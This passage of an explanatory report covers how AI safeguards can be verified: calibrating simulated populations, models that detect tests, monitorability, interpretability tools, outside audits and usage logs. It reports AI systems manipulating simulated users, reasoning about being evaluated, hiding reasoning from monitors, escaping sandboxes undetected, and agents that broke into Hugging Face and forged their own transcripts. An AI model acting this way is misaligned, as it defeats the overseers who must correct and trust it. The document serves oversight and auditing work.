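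Researchers can instead correct the simulation with data from a smaller group of real people. A common version of this method, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, uses the estimate:

*H* + *w* × (*S*(all) − *S*(same))

*H* is the average answer of the real people, *S*(same) is the average answer of simulations of those same people, and *S*(all) is the average for a much larger simulated group. The weight *w* depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the real ones. Suppose a false claim is accepted by 42 per cent of the real people, 50 per cent of their simulations and 53 per cent of the large simulated group. If *w* is 1, the estimate is 45 per cent. The simulated figure is 8 points too high where researchers can check it, so they subtract 8 points from the large group's figure as well.

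The better a simulation predicts individuals, the fewer real people are needed. If the correlation between simulated and real answers is *ρ*, simulations can reduce the number of real people needed by a fraction of at most about *ρ*², however many are run. The digital twins tested on new studies had a correlation of about 0.2, which would cut a group of 1,570 people by 4 per cent, to about 1,510. A correlation of 0.7 would cut it to about 800. The real people must also be a random sample of the population the claim covers, so calibration on American adults would not justify a claim about Indian teenagers.

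Checking one human model with another is circular unless data from real people enters at some point. For example, Simile plans to build a model that predicts how accurate its simulations are, and that model would also need testing against people. Likewise, a simulated reader adds little to a filter for manipulative messages if both learned from the same human ratings, because they may miss the same messages.

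Simulated users can also change a chatbot's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the simulated users conversed differently. Testers can still use simulated users to compare two versions of a chatbot, but should not quote the resulting failure rate as the rate in real use.

### Models that recognise tests

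A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

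A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the findings. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily conclude that it is, or behave differently. But if it did, tests could greatly understate how often it fails. Suppose a model manipulates users in 2 per cent of the conversations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test conversations, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.08 per cent, which is 25 times too low. They will have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing no failures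 in 3,000 trials.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of this difficulty. Companies commonly have another AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. However, models increasingly do difficult work without writing it down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best model AISI had tested could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when asked, though they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

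Monitors that see only actions also miss a lot. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

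AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A months-long attempt to win an engineer's trust would leave many messages for a monitor to find. Monitors may be less useful against a misleading sentence in an otherwise good answer, which might need little reasoning and look like ordinary work.

The risk that a system will recognise when it is being tested is greatest for general AI systems that can work out what their overseers want to see. It matters much less for a simple filter on a simulator, which only sorts requests into permitted and forbidden ones. That sorting doesn't require the filter to distinguish a tester's request from a customer's.

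### Reading a model's internal activity

Investigators can also examine what a model represents internally, whether or not it writes it down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for translating this activity into sentences:

1. The researchers record the model's activity at one point in a text, which is a long list of numbers.
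2. One copy of the model describes the list in words.
3. Another copy sees only the words and tries to rebuild the list.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list closely matches the original.

A description that leaves out important information makes the list harder to rebuild, so descriptions become more informative during training. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method can also reveal a model's guesses about a user's gender or occupation, so an auditor could use it to look for violations of a promise not to profile users.

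The translations can be wrong. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. A translation that mentions no plan to deceive also doesn't prove that the model has none.

Establishing what a model uses a belief for is even harder. Suppose a translation shows that a medical chatbot believes a patient is frightened. The chatbot might use this belief to reassure the patient or to exploit the fear. An investigator could test whether the chatbot was using the belief by suppressing it inside the model and seeing whether the reply changes. People would still have to judge whether the use was fair, so Garrabrant's doubt that anyone could distinguish legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones still applies.

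*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic was putting more effort into practical tools of this kind. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading models' written reasoning in future. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translations of internal activity, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Developers can use them to find problems that other tests missed, but not to certify that a model is safe.

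Inspection is better at disproving a safety claim than at proving one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a language model. Their method helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Like Deeb and Roger, they found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed only to hide knowledge. If a company says that it has removed its model's knowledge of how to exploit people's fears, an auditor can refute the claim by finding that knowledge, but failing to find it doesn't prove the claim, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

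### Outside auditors

Most of these checks require access that only the developer can give. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. An auditor who is brought in only after an incident may find the evidence incomplete.

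*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model involved. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful forgeries.

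Auditors need some rights in place before anything goes wrong. A developer could agree to preserve the exact version of any model involved in an incident, and to store records where the model can't change them. For a population simulator, auditors would also need the full history of requests, since the simulator's answers don't show what its users did with them.

An auditor should check both that a safeguard works and that it is switched on. According to Henry, OpenAI said that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But that monitoring wasn't running at the time. Testers can check that a safeguard is on during normal operation by submitting harmless requests that should trigger an alarm, without telling the staff who receive the alarm.

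### Usage records and privacy

Records of real use show how customers behave when they haven't been told about a test, but the records also contain private information. Bonagiri and colleagues want the operators of high-risk digital twins to keep audit logs and a history of who gave which permissions. They also want affected people to be able to learn whether a decision came from a person, a twin or an institution acting on a twin's predictions. The log of a clinic's simulations could reveal as much about a patient as the medical file, so access to it needs limits too.

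A company could protect users' privacy by keeping the records itself and letting auditors run queries that return only totals. For example, an auditor could ask how many customers tested more than 1,000 versions of a political message, then request the text for only those accounts, with names removed. Some people could still be identified, because a detailed description of a simulated person may fit only one real person.

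Random samples of requests are good for detecting common misuse but usually miss rare offenders. If 1 request in 1,000 is manipulative, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one manipulative request. But a fraudster who made 500 requests out of 100 million would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing in a sample that size. Auditors should therefore also look for suspicious patterns across whole accounts.

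The auditor must choose the sample of usage records, because a company that wanted to hide misuse could leave out the records that show it. Outsiders can still learn from data that a company chooses to release. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* notes, for example, that the company has released a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude.

Auditors can make records harder to falsify by having the company send them a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. Any later change to the log will produce a different fingerprint. This doesn't show that the original log was complete, so auditors can also send requests from secret accounts and check whether they all appear in the log.

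Auditors can test the checks on who may use a model by submitting fake applications. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access programme and enforcement against accounts that break the rules, so such checks already exist for general AI systems. If a company that sells simulations rejected all 60 applications that auditors sent from invented fraudsters, its true acceptance rate for similar fraudsters could still be about 5 per cent.

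It is much harder to check what approved users do with the results. A health ministry and a propagandist might both ask which vaccine rumour frightens parents most, and their requests would look the same in the log. An auditor could compare the ministry's requests with the corrections it later published, but a campaign or an intelligence service would probably refuse to show how it used its predictions.

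### After the weights are public

None of these records exist for a private copy of a model such as Chiron. Its developers can count downloads, but not the copies people pass on or the messages they test on it.

Testers can still check some claims before a release. They can try to remove a model's safeguards, retrain it on human data and measure what it can then do. The result is a better guide to the model's eventual uses than a test of the official version. Testers also have to allow for the chance that someone later finds a better training method for restoring a missing ability.

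Even a well-verified limit on access may protect people only for a while. AISI found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These figures don't measure how well models predict people, but if the gap is similar for human models, a company that keeps its simulator private will have only months before others can download an equivalent.

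### Which safeguards people can check now

From the most to the least verifiable today, the main safeguards rank roughly as follows:

| Safeguard | Best available check | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of large groups on a company's simulator | Inspect the service and try to describe one person | Use of copies elsewhere |
| A rule that chatbots use only accurate arguments | Check claims and run trials with people | Misleading use of true facts |
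| A filter on requests to a simulator | Pay attackers and measure their success rate | Attackers more skilled than the testers |
| Approval of users | Send fake applicants and inspect records | What users do with predictions |
| Consent to the use of personal data | Inspect known organisations | Shadow twins |
| Removal of knowledge about people | Retrain the model and inspect its internal activity | Knowledge that both checks miss |
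| Training that penalises changes in tastes | Test it on simulated users | Long-term effects on real people |
| Training not to manipulate overseers | Combine tests, monitoring and internal inspection | Behaviour in rare, important decisions |
| Research-only terms for public weights | Look for open violations | Nearly all private use |

The accuracy rule ranks high because Costello and colleagues have tested chatbots with and without it on real people. Penalties for changing users' tastes rank much lower, although an auditor could easily confirm that a company's code subtracts the penalty. To find out whether the penalty works, researchers would have to follow people for months and compare them with similar people who used a different recommender.

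Training a system not to manipulate its overseers is the safeguard that bears most directly on losing control of AI, but it ranks second from the bottom for ease of verification. The training might fail only once, in a situation that no test had reproduced. Developers who can't verify it can still limit what one deceived person can do. If a company says that three people must independently approve every release, an auditor can read the procedure, check past approvals and ask an employee to try releasing a harmless test model alone.
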